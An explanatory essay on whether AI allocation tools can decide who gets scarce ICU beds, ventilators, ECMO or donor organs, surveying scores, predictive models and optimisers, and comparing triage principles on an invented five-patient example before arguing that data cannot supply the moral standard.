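# Can AI tools settle who should get scarce intensive care, or only apply a standard people have chosen?

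## Scarce life-saving treatment and the tools that help to allocate it

Triage means sorting patients by priority when a hospital cannot treat them all at once. In intensive care, two patients sometimes need the same bed or machine. Shaw, Sethi and Block (2021) present such a case to doctors in *Five things every clinician should know about AI ethics in intensive care*. Two people with COVID-19 need a ventilator, and the doctor judges them equally ill, but the hospital can ventilate only one. The hospital's artificial intelligence (AI) system for such decisions recommends one patient, who is White, over the other, who is Black, without showing its data or reasons. The doctor wonders how the system produced this recommendation and whether the recommendation is morally right.

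The case is invented, but similar tools exist. An allocation tool is any score, predictive model, optimiser or language model that people use to rank patients for a scarce treatment. Every ranking depends on a standard, which is a principle, or a weighted mix of principles, for deciding which patients should come first. A hospital committee that builds or buys an allocation tool therefore needs to know whether the tool could supply the standard or can only apply one that people have already chosen.

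### What runs short

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Staff monitor their vital signs around the clock and support the heart, lungs and kidneys with drugs and machines. An ICU "bed" means all of this care, including the nurses. *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction* (2025) attributes the limited number of beds to the cost of setting them up and running them. A ventilator pushes air into the lungs, usually through a tube in the windpipe, when a patient cannot breathe well enough alone. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one New York City health system had 263 ventilators before the pandemic. Between March and June 2020, it put 2,365 patients on ventilators, though not all at the same time.

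Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps blood out of the body, through a membrane that adds oxygen, and back in, so that a patient can survive for days or weeks with a heart or lungs that barely work. In *ECMO during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Heinsar, Peek and Fraser (2020) call it a last resort for "the sickest of the sick", with inherent complications and a high cost. They say doctors should first try cheaper measures, such as turning the patient face down. Few hospitals offer ECMO. Many patients die despite it, and survival differed sharply among the early COVID-19 reports. However, pooled results for 429 patients in two trials showed lower mortality with ECMO than with conventional care.

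Donor organs are always scarce, not only during pandemics. Nearly 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and more than a dozen of them die each day, according to a US health department release reprinted in *HHS Announces Winners of the 2026 Prize Challenge* (Roth, 2026). Fewer than 7,000 living people donate a kidney each year, and hearts come only from deceased donors.

Staff can give a bed, a ventilator or an ECMO machine to someone else when a patient recovers or dies, or take it away sooner. Walsh and colleagues distinguish front-end triage, which decides who starts on a ventilator, from back-end triage, which periodically reviews who keeps one. Doctors and ethicists disagree on whether a hospital may withdraw a ventilator from one patient to save another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2023) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*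 that New York's protocol has an explicit mechanism for withdrawal, while Maryland's has none.

A donor heart survives only briefly outside a body, so it has to be matched quickly. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation*, stress that the match is also irrevocable and that nobody knows which donor will come next. A committee can correct a poor forecast about a ventilated patient at the next day's review, but it cannot reassign a transplanted heart, and the forecast for a transplant has to reach years ahead.

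### Scores, models, optimisers and language models

A clinical score is a sum of points that a doctor could work out by hand. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) rates six organ systems and adds the ratings into a total from 0 to 24, where a higher total means worse organ failure. Walsh and colleagues report that nearly all crisis protocols for ventilators rely on it. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, patients with up to 7 points have high priority, those with 8 to 11 have medium priority, and those with 12 or more have low priority. A lottery breaks ties. *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* (2026) describes software that calculates the total. Its developers wanted it partly because human raters differ when they score the same patient, and they built and checked it on 6,953 admissions to four Swedish ICUs.

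*AI ethics for the everyday intensivist* (2025) distinguishes rule-based, yes-or-no algorithms from systems that learn from large data sets. A trained predictive model is the second kind. Its builders choose an outcome to forecast, called the target, and supply the records of past patients. A fitting procedure then finds the combination of measurements that best forecasts the target. For example, the model in *An interpretable machine learning algorithm* forecasts death within the next 48 hours, and its forecast changes during the stay, whereas most older scores use only the values at admission.

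Such models can predict ICU mortality more accurately than conventional scores. *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care* (Beil, Proft and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison in which new methods reached 0.88 and conventional scores reached 0.78 at most. These figures are the probability that a method assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would give 0.5. The advantage tends to shrink when a model is used at a hospital that did not supply its training data.

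An optimiser searches many allocation policies for the one that does best on an objective that people have written down. Li and colleagues built one for ventilators using data from 11,773 ICU admissions. In their simulated shortages, the program gained a point for each patient who left hospital alive and lost a point for each death. It also lost a small amount for each ventilator in use, and received a penalty when the racial and ethnic mix of ventilated patients drifted from that of arriving patients. The researchers set the size of that penalty. With about half the ventilators needed, the resulting policy reached 85.4% on a scale where 100% is the number of survivors with no shortage. The SOFA protocol reached 80.9% and a plain lottery 75.2%. These figures assume that every patient left without a ventilator dies at once, though the researchers also tried a milder assumption. The optimiser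 was also trained on survival, so one would expect it to do well on that measure.

Optimisers can also plan for organs that have yet to arrive. Zilberstein and colleagues give a small example. A heart of blood type O, which suits anyone, arrives when there are two candidates, one with type AB and one with type O. The AB patient would benefit slightly more, so a policy that considers only the current heart gives it to them. The next heart is type A, which the type O patient cannot take, so it goes to waste and the total benefit is 10 units. Had the type O patient received the first heart and the AB patient the second, the total would have been 19. Benefit here means years of life gained, but the method accepts any other measure people prefer, including one that favours a disadvantaged group.

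A user can describe two patients to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and ask it to choose between them without giving it a points table or a written objective. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine models, most of them now some generations old, pairs of kidney patients described by features such as age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The models nearly always named a patient, and rarely chose a coin flip when the researchers offered one. Any ranking of patients behind these answers came from the models' training, and nobody wrote it down for a committee to inspect. The researchers present the work as a diagnostic exercise and do not propose clinical use.

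### What hospitals use in 2026

Organ allocation already uses formal rankings. Every American lung candidate has a Composite Allocation Score, and for each organ offer the candidate with the most points has the highest priority, according to *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the transplant system. The score is a weighted sum of factors such as medical urgency and distance from the donor. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early analyses found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The United States still allocates hearts by six tiers of urgency, and in early 2026 the weights for a heart score were undecided. Britain ranks liver patients partly by a statistical forecast of how much longer each would live with a transplant.

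ICU doctors routinely use SOFA to describe how ill a patient is, but the crisis protocols that would rank patients by their scores have mostly gone unused. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025) tested triage scores on patients from 22 Midwestern hospitals over the first two years of the pandemic, and none of those hospitals had activated its crisis protocol or run out of ventilators. The evidence on ventilator rules therefore comes largely from simulation, whereas organ allocation produces a daily record of who received what.

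*The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026) lists 26 AI products approved for ICU use. None is intended for allocating beds, but some come close. Pacmed Critical, for example, forecasts whether a patient will die or return to the ICU within seven days, which is relevant to deciding who can safely leave and free a bed. The list probably omits some software that hospitals use, because purely administrative software usually falls outside medical device law. Freyer and colleagues found no approved generative system for managing resources across a unit, and they class such systems as research.

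The ventilator and heart optimisers are also still at the research stage. There is little evidence from practice even for ordinary forecasting. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field in October and found that most models rest on past records from single hospitals, and that few have been shown to improve outcomes for patients once in use. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Bhat, 2026) summarises a meeting in Toronto where speakers reported progress in organ matching and survival forecasts but still wanted clinicians to oversee both.

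### Prediction, rule and decision

A recommendation like the one in Shaw and colleagues' case merges three layers: a prediction, a rule and a decision. The prediction is what will probably happen to a patient. The rule uses the predictions to rank patients, which turns a standard into something a clerk or a computer can follow. The decision is the choice of who gets the bed.

Suppose a model forecasts that Patient A has an 80% chance of surviving with an intensive care bed and 60% without it, while Patient B has a 50% chance with it and 10% without. A has the better prognosis, or chance of surviving if treated. B has the larger survival gain, because treatment raises B's chance by 40 percentage points and A's by 20. The same forecasts therefore put A first if the rule ranks patients by prognosis and B first if it ranks them by survival gain. The decision may still depart from either ranking,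 for example if B refuses treatment or a doctor notices that the model lacked a test result.

In *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues (2025) built a simulator that separates the forecasts from the allocation policy. One model forecasts how long a patient would live on the waiting list, and another how long a particular heart would last in that patient. The policy uses these forecasts to order the list. A third model predicts whether the transplant centre will accept the offered heart, which in reality centres usually decline. The forecast of how long the heart would last put pairs of transplants in the right order only 60% of the time, against 73% for survival on the waiting list. The model of the centres' decisions was much more accurate, scoring about 90% on a comparable scale. Any rule that ranks patients by years gained therefore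 depends on the least accurate of the three models.

Each layer can change without the others changing. In 2026 the board of the US organ network changed the weights in the lung score by emergency action, to place lungs more efficiently and shorten their travel. HRSA announced that all lung candidates had new scores, though their lungs had not changed. Decisions can also depart from the rule. In October 2025, HRSA's preliminary analyses found that organs were going to patients out of ranked order more often, an increase that correlated with the introduction of the lung score.

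The allocation rule also determines whether a forecast raises or lowers a patient's priority. Severe organ failure lowers priority under the SOFA protocol, while the American heart tiers give the most urgent patients higher priority. Writers on the subject do not always separate the forecast from the standard for using it. Heinsar and colleagues recommend prediction models to help choose ECMO patients, and then ask units to select "the most deserving candidates" by age, other illnesses and days on a ventilator. A model trained on survival can forecast a patient's chance of surviving, but judging who is most deserving also requires a standard.

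Beil and colleagues argue that data from AI models alone cannot resolve a dispute about how to act on a probability. But they go too far when they claim that, for a single patient, there is no objective difference between a predicted mortality of 10% and one of 90%. A committee makes rules for many patients, and if the forecasts are sound, giving ten beds to patients with a predicted mortality of 10% will result in about nine survivors, compared with about one if the beds go to patients at 90%. The forecasts therefore matter a great deal to anyone who cares about the number of survivors. People usually dispute how much that number should count compared with urgency or an equal chance for everyone.

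### What "settle" could mean

In the weakest sense, a tool settles a case if it selects the patient once someone has supplied a standard. The SOFA protocol with its lottery does this with pencil and paper. A predictive model may do it with better forecasts, and an optimiser may do it while taking the next donor into account.

A tool might instead relieve people of the choice. The hospital in Shaw and colleagues' case uses AI partly to "remove treating clinicians from triage decisions", so that a doctor would not have to choose between two people at the bedside. A lottery would do this equally well. Neither method necessarily removes responsibility for the result. Shaw and colleagues hold that clinicians remain ethically and legally responsible for treatment decisions.

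A tool would achieve more if it produced agreement on a standard. During the pandemic, American states' protocols differed over whether youth or earlier illness should count, and Li and colleagues cite this variation as a reason to use machine learning to design protocols from evidence. To know whether a tool had settled the matter in this sense, one would have to find out whether people who had disagreed now accept the same standard, and whether they accept it because they find the reasons for it convincing or because they defer to a machine. Even if they all agreed, the standard could be a bad one.

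In the most ambitious sense of "settle", the tool would discover the correct standard, much as a clinical trial shows which drug works, and its finding would hold even if the public disliked it. This assumes that a correct standard exists. Dickerson and colleagues write that in kidney allocation there is often "no single objective correct answer". Many philosophers think that moral questions do have true answers, but they would still have to explain what in a hospital's records could count as evidence for one standard over another.

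## Stating the standard: rival principles applied to the same five patients

*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) sorts eight candidate principles into four groups. A hospital can treat people equally, by lottery or in order of arrival. It can favour the worst off, meaning either the sickest or the youngest. It can maximise benefit, counted in lives or in years of life. Or it can favour people who will be useful to others, or who have been in the past. Persad and colleagues leave out ability to pay, which they do not regard as plausible for life-saving treatment.

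They also reject the idea that doctors can avoid this choice by following "medical need", writing that "there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation". Biology determines a patient's chance of surviving a transplant, but not whether a good chance should give the patient priority.

Suppose an ICU has two free beds and five patients waiting for them, and suppose the forecasts are correct. The figures are invented.

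| Patient | Age | Survival with a bed | Survival without | Years left if saved | Arrival | Survival gain (percentage points) | Expected life-years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60% | 40% | 45 | third | 20 | 9.0 |
| B | 72 | 80% | 20% | 10 | fifth | 60 | 6.0 |
| C | 45 | 90% | 75% | 30 | first | 15 | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 35% | 5% | 14 | fourth | 30 | 4.2 |
| E | 50 | 10% | 2% | 20 | second | 8 | 1.6 |

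The last column shows the survival gain multiplied by the years left, so A's figure is 0.20 × 45 = 9. The two beds go to a different pair of patients under each of six simple rules.

| Rule | Who gets the beds | Expected survivors among the five | Expected life-years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest survival with a bed | B and C | 2.17 | 10.5 |
| Largest survival gain | B and D | 2.32 | 10.2 |
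| Most life-years gained | A and B | 2.22 | 15.0 |
| Sickest first (lowest survival without a bed) | D and E | 1.80 | 5.8 |
| Youngest first | A and C | 1.77 | 13.5 |
| First come, first served | C and E | 1.65 | 6.1 |
| Lottery | any two, each patient having a 40% chance | 1.95 | 10.1 |

With no beds, 1.42 of the five patients would survive on average, which is the sum of the "survival without" column. Each bed adds the survival gain of the patient who gets it. Giving the beds to B and D adds 0.60 and 0.30, for a total of 2.32. The best and worst rules differ by an average of 0.67 survivors per group, or 67 deaths over a hundred such groups.

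Each patient gets a bed under at least two of the six rules and misses out under at least three. A more accurate model might change the percentages, but the committee would still have to choose which column to sort by.

### Saving the most lives

Saving the most lives is attractive because each person counts once and nobody has to judge whose life is worth more. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, recommend it as a rule of thumb for utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one likely to do the most good. Vinay, Baumann and Biller-Andorno (2021), in *Ethics of ICU triage during COVID-19*, point out that egalitarians can also favour it, out of equal respect for every person.

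The principle can mean ranking patients by prognosis or by survival gain, which again favour different patients. If the hospital ranks by prognosis, B and C get the beds, and on average 1.70 of them survive. If it ranks by survival gain, B and D get the beds, and on average only 1.15 of them survive. The ICU's survival rate is much lower in the second case, but more of the five patients live on average, because C would probably have recovered without intensive care. A committee that wants to save lives should therefore rank patients by survival gain.

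Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) make much the same point in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*. They give priority to people who could recover if treated, ahead of those who will probably die anyway and those who will probably recover without help. Savulescu and colleagues compare a patient who has a 90% chance of recovery with one who has a 10% chance, both in respiratory failure and needing the last ventilator. If neither would survive without it, each patient's prognosis equals their survival gain. The two differ when the alternative to an ICU bed is an ordinary ward, where many patients survive.

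The best-known attack on counting lives comes from the philosopher John Taurek in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagines that he owns a supply of a life-saving drug. One person, David, needs all of it, and five others need a fifth each. Most people think he ought to save the five. Taurek disagrees, and says he might well give the drug to David if David were his friend. Many people would allow him to do so. But he argues that merely liking someone does not override a real duty. If he had signed a contract to deliver the drug to the five, his fondness for David would not release him from it. He concludes that he probably had no duty to save the five.

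Taurek then supposes that the drug belongs to David. Someone tells David that five deaths would be worse than one, and David asks, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and none of the five suffers more than one death. Taurek thinks David may keep his drug, and sees no reason why another owner who cares about David must act differently. If he had no such attachment, Taurek would flip a coin to give all six an equal chance.

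In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) tests this reasoning on a choice between saving one stranger's life and saving another stranger's arm. Suppose the second stranger may save his own arm and let the first die. If everyone else's duties must match his, a bystander has no duty to save the life rather than the arm, which is hard to believe. Parfit asks whether some difference between the second stranger and the bystander could explain why only the bystander must save the life. An obvious candidate is that the arm is the second stranger's own. People may have some licence to favour themselves that does not extend to third parties acting for them.

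A hospital is in the bystander's position, since its own life is not at stake and it should have no personal ties to the patients. Taurek himself grants that an army doctor must give the army's drug to five soldiers rather than to a foreign friend. The parallel is imperfect, because the friend has no claim on the army's stock, whereas all the patients have a claim on the hospital. A better reply to Taurek is to consider the choice before the six people know which of them will need the whole dose. Each then has a five-in-six chance of survival if the rule is to save the five, and a one-in-two chance if someone flips a coin. Vinay and colleagues report that many people think triage can be justified well by contractualism, under which rules are justified by what everyone affected would agree to in advance. This gives David an answer, though it may not console him.

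In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor holds that people don't have to choose between the two camps, because they can accept that numbers matter and still value equal chances.

### Saving the most years

If saving a life is good, saving more years of it seems better. White and Lo (2020), in *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds*, consider it inadequate to count only the patients who leave hospital alive. They expect many people to favour a patient who stands to lose 40 years over one whose chronic illness will be fatal within a few years. Savulescu and colleagues go further, saying that for a utilitarian the number of lives saved does not matter in itself, only how long and how good the extra life is. On this view, age matters only as a guide to the years remaining, so an older patient who would outlive a younger one should come first.

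Switching from survival gain to life-years moves a bed from D to A, which adds 4.8 expected life-years and reduces expected survivors by 0.1. This result depends on subtracting each patient's expected outcome without a bed. If a programmer instead multiplied the chance of survival with a bed by the years left, A and C would tie at 27 and B would drop to 8. The beds would then go to A and C, and B would not get one, even though a bed improves B's chances the most.

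Harris (1985), in *The Value of Life*, objects that everyone who wants to live has the same thing at stake, the rest of their life. Nobody knows how long that will be, and a short remainder can be as precious to one person as a long one is to another. Harris imagines that he has terminal cancer and about six months to live, and is then hurt in an accident. If the rescuers pass him over because of the cancer, he suffers a second misfortune because of the first, which he calls a double injustice.

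Harris also shows that adding up years can lead to strange choices. Suppose one drug would extend 121,000 lives by a month each, and another would extend 1,000 lives by ten years each. The first yields 121,000 months and the second 120,000, so under a strict life-years rule the first drug is better. He admits that other cases are difficult for his own position. If one dialysis patient would live six months and another ten years, many people would choose the second, although both patients want to live just as much.

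Persad and colleagues accept that years matter but think it also matters who receives them, since a year may do more for someone who has had few. They also say a few weeks may be too small a benefit to weigh against a large one, which answers Harris's drugs example. In their guidance for a pandemic, Emanuel and colleagues use remaining years of life only to decide between patients with similar chances of survival. Under that rule, D would not lose the bed to A simply because A has more years to live, since their chances of survival differ widely.

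Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) also count how good the years are. Persad and colleagues cite a British scale on which a year with moderately impaired mobility counts as 0.85 of a healthy year. Suppose B uses a wheelchair. At 0.85, B's 6.0 life-years become 5.1 QALYs, and B keeps the bed. At any rating below 0.75, B falls behind C and loses the bed, even though it would do just as much for B's survival. Someone who has adapted to a wheelchair may reasonably value another year as much as anyone else does. Emanuel and colleagues advise against using QALYs in an emergency, partly because collecting the information takes time and partly because of the ethical and legal problems.

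### The sickest first

A doctor may treat the sickest patient first because that person is in the most immediate danger, while the others may recover unaided or there may be time to save them later. Sekulić, Likić and Matas (2020), in *How to allocate intensive care resources during the COVID-19 pandemic*, defend this approach as respecting the right to life however old or ill a person is. They distrust choosing patients by predicted outcome because they do not consider such predictions an exact science.

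In the example, the rule gives a bed to E, whose chance of survival rises from 2% to 10%. The same bed would have raised B's chance from 20% to 80%. Persad and colleagues have a more fundamental objection than this neglect of prognosis, which is that when a shortage lasts, how ill someone is today is morally arbitrary. A patient with slowly worsening liver disease may look healthy beside someone in acute liver failure, yet end up worse off because no liver is available when she needs one. They call the principle inherently flawed, meaning that it counts something irrelevant, and would exclude it even from a mixed standard.

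That seems too severe. Survival without treatment is one of the two numbers in a survival gain, so ranking by survival gain already gives urgency some influence. D has only a 5% chance of surviving without a bed and gets one under both rules. Persad and colleagues can still fairly object to counting urgency even when treatment would do little good. Sekulić and colleagues concede that treating the sickest first works until new cases overrun the ICU, after which a utilitarian approach has to replace it. But that is when a committee needs a standard for choosing between patients. Croatia, whose experience they describe, had added capacity and kept its case numbers down.

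### The youngest first, and a fair innings

A patient can also be badly off because they have had few years of life so far. White and Lo give younger patients priority for this reason, and deny that the young are worth more or more useful. Critics call such rules ageist. Persad and colleagues reply that age differs from sex or race because everyone passes through different ages. Today's 65-year-old would have had priority at 25.

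Applied strictly, the principle ignores how much treatment would help. C would get a bed for being 45, despite having a 75% chance of surviving without one. A two-month-old baby would also come before a 20-year-old, which Persad and colleagues find wrong. They think the 20-year-old's death is worse because she has formed plans and others have invested years in her upbringing. Their complete lives system therefore gives people between roughly 15 and 40 the best chance of treatment, and the youngest and oldest a lower one.

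Harris examines a more moderate idea, the fair innings. If 70 years is a reasonable share of life, everyone younger has an equal claim to reach 70, and any years beyond that are a bonus that others may claim when there is not enough for all. Only B has passed 70, so B has no chance of a bed, despite being the patient who would benefit most. The other four would draw lots for the two beds, each with a 50% chance, and on average about 1.8 of the five patients would survive.

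The threshold is also hard to maintain. When a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old need the same dialysis machine, the hospital should toss a coin under this rule. But the 30-year-old can argue that it is fairer to treat her, because the other patient has already had ten more years. Repeated often enough, this argument turns a fair innings rule into youngest first. Harris offers a possible reply: if most people need seven minutes to run a mile, someone allowed four minutes has no fairer a chance than someone allowed three, and 40 years may likewise be no nearer to a full life than 30. He finds the analogy only partly convincing, since people also value the distance they have covered.

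Harris settles for a deliberately vague rule. A hospital may prefer the younger patient only when no reasonable person would doubt that the older one is near old age and the younger one is not. Otherwise it should choose at random. Doctors might manage with that, but anyone who programs the rule has to specify a number, which Harris refused to do. D, who is 60, could gain or lose a bed depending on that number. Wagland, in *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life*, describes both ideas as another attempt to give ageism an egalitarian justification.

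### Order of arrival and lotteries

First come, first served requires no forecast. The American Thoracic Society, a body of lung and intensive care specialists, once defended it for ICU beds as a natural lottery, according to Persad and colleagues. It also spares doctors from taking a machine away from someone already using it.

First come, first served favours people with money, information and a car, because they get there sooner. Emanuel and colleagues add that it also favours people who live near a hospital, and penalises those who fell ill late because they had followed public health advice. In the example it produces the fewest survivors, because C arrived first and needs a bed less than anyone else, while E arrived second and can hardly benefit.

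A real lottery removes the advantage of wealth. It is quick and hard to corrupt, and it fits Taurek's view that equal concern means equal chances. Among the five patients it would save more people on average than order of arrival, sickest first or youngest first, because those rules happen to choose patients who gain little from a bed. But it gives E the same 40% chance of a bed as B, even though a bed raises E's chance of survival by 8 percentage points and B's by 60. Persad and colleagues think it is inappropriate to choose at random between someone who can gain 40 years and someone who can gain four months.

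Most defenders therefore keep the lottery for patients who are roughly alike. For these patients, Emanuel and colleagues prefer a lottery to finer forecasts, which doctors under pressure could not make reliably. An allocation tool can always forecast 61.3% for one patient and 60.9% for another, so someone has to decide how small a difference should count as a tie.

### Priority to health workers

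One reason to treat nurses and doctors first is that those who recover can save others. Persad and colleagues call this instrumental value and separate it from reciprocity, which repays people for risks they have already taken. Emanuel and colleagues want health workers and others who keep critical services running to go first for tests, vaccines, ICU beds and ventilators.

The practical argument is much stronger for a vaccine than for a ventilator. Emanuel and colleagues admit that nobody can be sure a worker ill enough to need a ventilator will return to work during the pandemic. They instead justify priority as recognition of the risks such workers took, and hope it will discourage absence. The people who decide which jobs are essential may also abuse that power by favouring the well connected. Judgments of usefulness can extend well beyond a person's job, as they did in the 1960s when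 Seattle's dialysis committees weighed social worth and favoured parents and churchgoers.

Suppose E is an intensive care nurse. If health workers have absolute priority, E takes one bed and the other goes to B, who has the largest survival gain. Expected survivors fall from 2.32 to 2.10. Giving E a bed would make up for this loss if it led, on average, to 0.22 more survivors elsewhere, but E has only a one-in-ten chance of leaving hospital alive. If the committee uses E's job only to break ties, it doesn't affect who gets a bed, because no two of the five patients have the same survival gain.

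### Beds, ECMO machines and organs

Several of these arguments depend on how long the shortage lasts and whether patients can wait. Kidney patients can often live for years on dialysis, which Emanuel and colleagues use to explain why waiting time counts for kidneys but should not decide who gets a ventilator. Persad and colleagues oppose using waiting time even for organs, because well-off patients can join several waiting lists. Treating the sickest first makes most sense when a shortage will soon end. Organ shortages do not end, so giving a liver to the sickest patient now leaves someone else without one later. The rule also gives transplant centres a reason to make their patients look sicker, and Persad and colleagues report that some have done so.

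ECMO again raises Taurek's conflict between saving one person and saving many. Savulescu and colleagues imagine one patient who needs ECMO and three staff to run it, and others who each need only a ventilator and one member of staff. If the chances of survival are equal, the hospital can save three people instead of one, so they rank ECMO below ventilation. Length of treatment matters in the same way, because a patient who needs a machine for four weeks may use time on it that could have saved four people who needed one week each. Doctors usually try a ventilator first, so the survival gain from ECMO should be measured against staying on the ventilator.

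The number of people who can be saved becomes an issue in organ allocation when one patient needs several organs. Persad and colleagues criticise American rules that let a single patient receive a heart, lungs and a liver that could have saved three people. Length of life also has a stronger claim to count in transplantation than in a pandemic. Emanuel and colleagues gave it a minor place partly because a pandemic leaves little time to gather information, whereas a transplant service has years of records. White and Lo note that American lung allocation already took expected survival after the transplant into account.

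People also disagree about whether doctors may withdraw a bed or ECMO machine from one patient to save another, a question that doesn't arise with transplanted organs. Emanuel and colleagues hold that withdrawing a ventilator to save someone else is not killing and does not need the patient's consent. Sekulić and colleagues say it means taking a life, and that no one has the right to do it. White and Lo would allow it, but say doctors should present the ventilator from the start as a trial of limited length, make the trial long enough to give the patient a real chance, and leave the decision to a separate triage team.

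This dispute can matter more than the choice of principle. Suppose C and E already occupy the two beds when the others arrive. If the hospital may not withdraw treatment, C and E stay whatever principle the committee has adopted, and the result is the same as under first come, first served, with 1.65 expected survivors. Germany adopted this rule by law at the end of 2022. Knochel, Schmolke and colleagues (2023) explain in *Translating theories of justice into a practice model for triage* that patients whose treatment has begun and is still medically justified are now excluded from any triage decision. They expect this to lead to more deaths than other approaches.

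### How pandemic guidelines combined the principles

Nearly everyone who writes about this concludes that a single principle is not enough. White and Lo describe a policy that many American hospitals were adopting in 2020. Each patient gets a score from 1 to 8, and lower scores get higher priority. The score combines the chance of leaving hospital alive, which doctors judge from the severity of the illness, with the effect of other diseases on longer-term survival. The policy subtracts points for essential workers and favors younger patients in ties. White and Lo object to rules that exclude whole groups, such as people with severe heart failure, because those rules apply a test to some patients and not to others. Under their policy, everyone who would normally qualify for intensive care stays eligible.

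If the severity measure tracks survival with a bed, and other diseases make no difference, this policy would put B and C first. If its bands are wide enough to put A level with B, age breaks the tie and A takes B's place. The recommendations of Emanuel and colleagues would probably move C down because C is likely to recover without a bed, and E down because E is unlikely to recover even with one. B would get one bed, and the other could go to D, who gains more from it, or to A, who has the better prognosis and more years ahead. The complete lives system clearly favours A but does not settle who gets the second bed. The 2009 paper proposing it describes it as a framework, not an algorithm. Emanuel and Persad helped to write both proposals, but youth was central in 2009 and by 2020 counted only where it agreed with maximising benefits.

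German doctors' and ethicists' organisations chose a different standard in their 2020 guideline, which ranks patients by their chance of surviving to hospital discharge, to keep deaths from triage low. It ignores how long patients would live afterwards and gives no priority to the young or to health workers. Knochel and colleagues trace this standard to Germany's constitution, which forbids weighing one human life against another. In 2006 the country's highest court ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, even if the passengers would die minutes later anyway.

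*Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions* (Aquino, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 guidelines from 13 countries, leaving out the United States because others had already reviewed its guidelines. Thirteen guidelines openly aimed at the greatest benefit for the greatest number, and eighteen used short-term survival as a criterion. They differed widely on other criteria. The table counts only guidelines that took an explicit position.

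| Criterion | Guidelines that use it | Guidelines that reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity scores | 12 | 1 |
| Exclusion of whole medical categories | 9 | 6 |
| Age | 12 | 3 |
| Disability | 9 | 1 |
| Social value | 1 | 6 |
| Order of arrival | 3 | 5 |
| Lottery | 2 | 1 |

*Among equity and dignity* (Perin and De Panfilis, 2021) reviewed 22 European documents and found that Belgium's intensive care society used order of arrival to choose between equally urgent patients, while the Swiss guideline said to avoid it.

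Aquino and colleagues found that the guidelines offered little or no help when their own principles conflicted. This is a more serious problem than differences between countries, which might simply reflect different values. An Australian and New Zealand guideline called for the greatest benefit to the greatest number and also for protecting vulnerable groups from disadvantage. Poorer patients more often have other illnesses that lower their chances, so the two aims can select different people. The guideline did not explain how much benefit a hospital should give up to protect vulnerable groups. The Swiss document prohibited discrimination by age and then excluded patients over 85, with a footnote that age predicts outcome. It turned a statistical fact into a rule of exclusion without defending the step, though this is not strictly a contradiction.

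Many guidelines relied on medical criteria because these seemed objective. In their review, Aquino and colleagues call this "naïve objectivism". Raters can differ when they score the same patient's frailty, and scores tested on other illnesses may fail on a new one. The review cites a study of 18 American ICUs in which SOFA predicted death from COVID-19 less well than age alone. Even a perfectly accurate score would not explain why a higher chance of survival should entitle a patient to a bed, as Persad and colleagues had argued a decade earlier. Aquino and colleagues still think such scores may be the best available protection against arbitrary decisions in a crisis, provided hospitals check whether the scores worsen existing inequalities. They advise people who write future guidelines to appeal to fewer principles and to take a clear position on what the guideline is for.

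Even a clear position may not decide which patients get intensive care. In *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, researchers gave eight Dutch triage teams the national guideline and the files of fictitious patients. The teams mostly followed the guideline, but some added their own considerations, in part to avoid ranking patients by age group.

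## Testing whether data can supply the standard

There is a five-step argument that a committee unable to agree on a standard cannot find one in its hospital's records. These records show how ill thousands of past patients were, what treatment they received and whether they lived.

1. A predictive model estimates the chance of an outcome for a patient under a treatment.
2. To rank patients, an allocation tool also needs a rule that states which outcomes count, and how much.
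3. The same estimates fit many rules. In the earlier table of five patients, six rules applied to one set of facts and forecasts chose six different pairs.
4. Better data make the estimates more accurate, but do not favour one rule over another.
5. So even perfect predictions would leave the rule open.

A little algebra shows where the rule comes in. Suppose a committee wants to give a bed to whoever will get the most value from it. For each patient, it takes the value V of every possible outcome, multiplies it by the amount a bed changes the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results:

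value of a bed = Σ V(outcome) × [P(outcome with a bed) − P(outcome without one)]

The model supplies the probabilities, but people have to choose V. If V is 0 for death and 1 for survival, a bed is worth 0.60 for B, who is 72, and 0.20 for A, who is 30. If V is the number of years left, a bed is worth 6.0 for B and 9.0 for A. The committee could also compromise by raising the years left to a power k, where k = 0 counts only lives and k = 1 counts every year equally. B then comes first if k is below about 0.73, and A if it is above. Hospital records can show how long patients like A go on to live, but they contain no evidence that k should be 0.7 rather than 0.8.

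The records may also show which patients doctors admitted in the past, and a model could learn to imitate those choices. It would then be applying the doctors' standard, and the committee would still have to ask whether those doctors had chosen well.

### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume described the general problem in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, reads this as a point about logic: a valid argument cannot have anything substantial in its conclusion that its premises lack. "A bed would raise B's chance of survival by 60 percentage points and E's by 8, so B should get the bed" is not valid. It becomes valid if someone adds a standard as a premise, in this case that a bed should go to whoever gains most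 from it.

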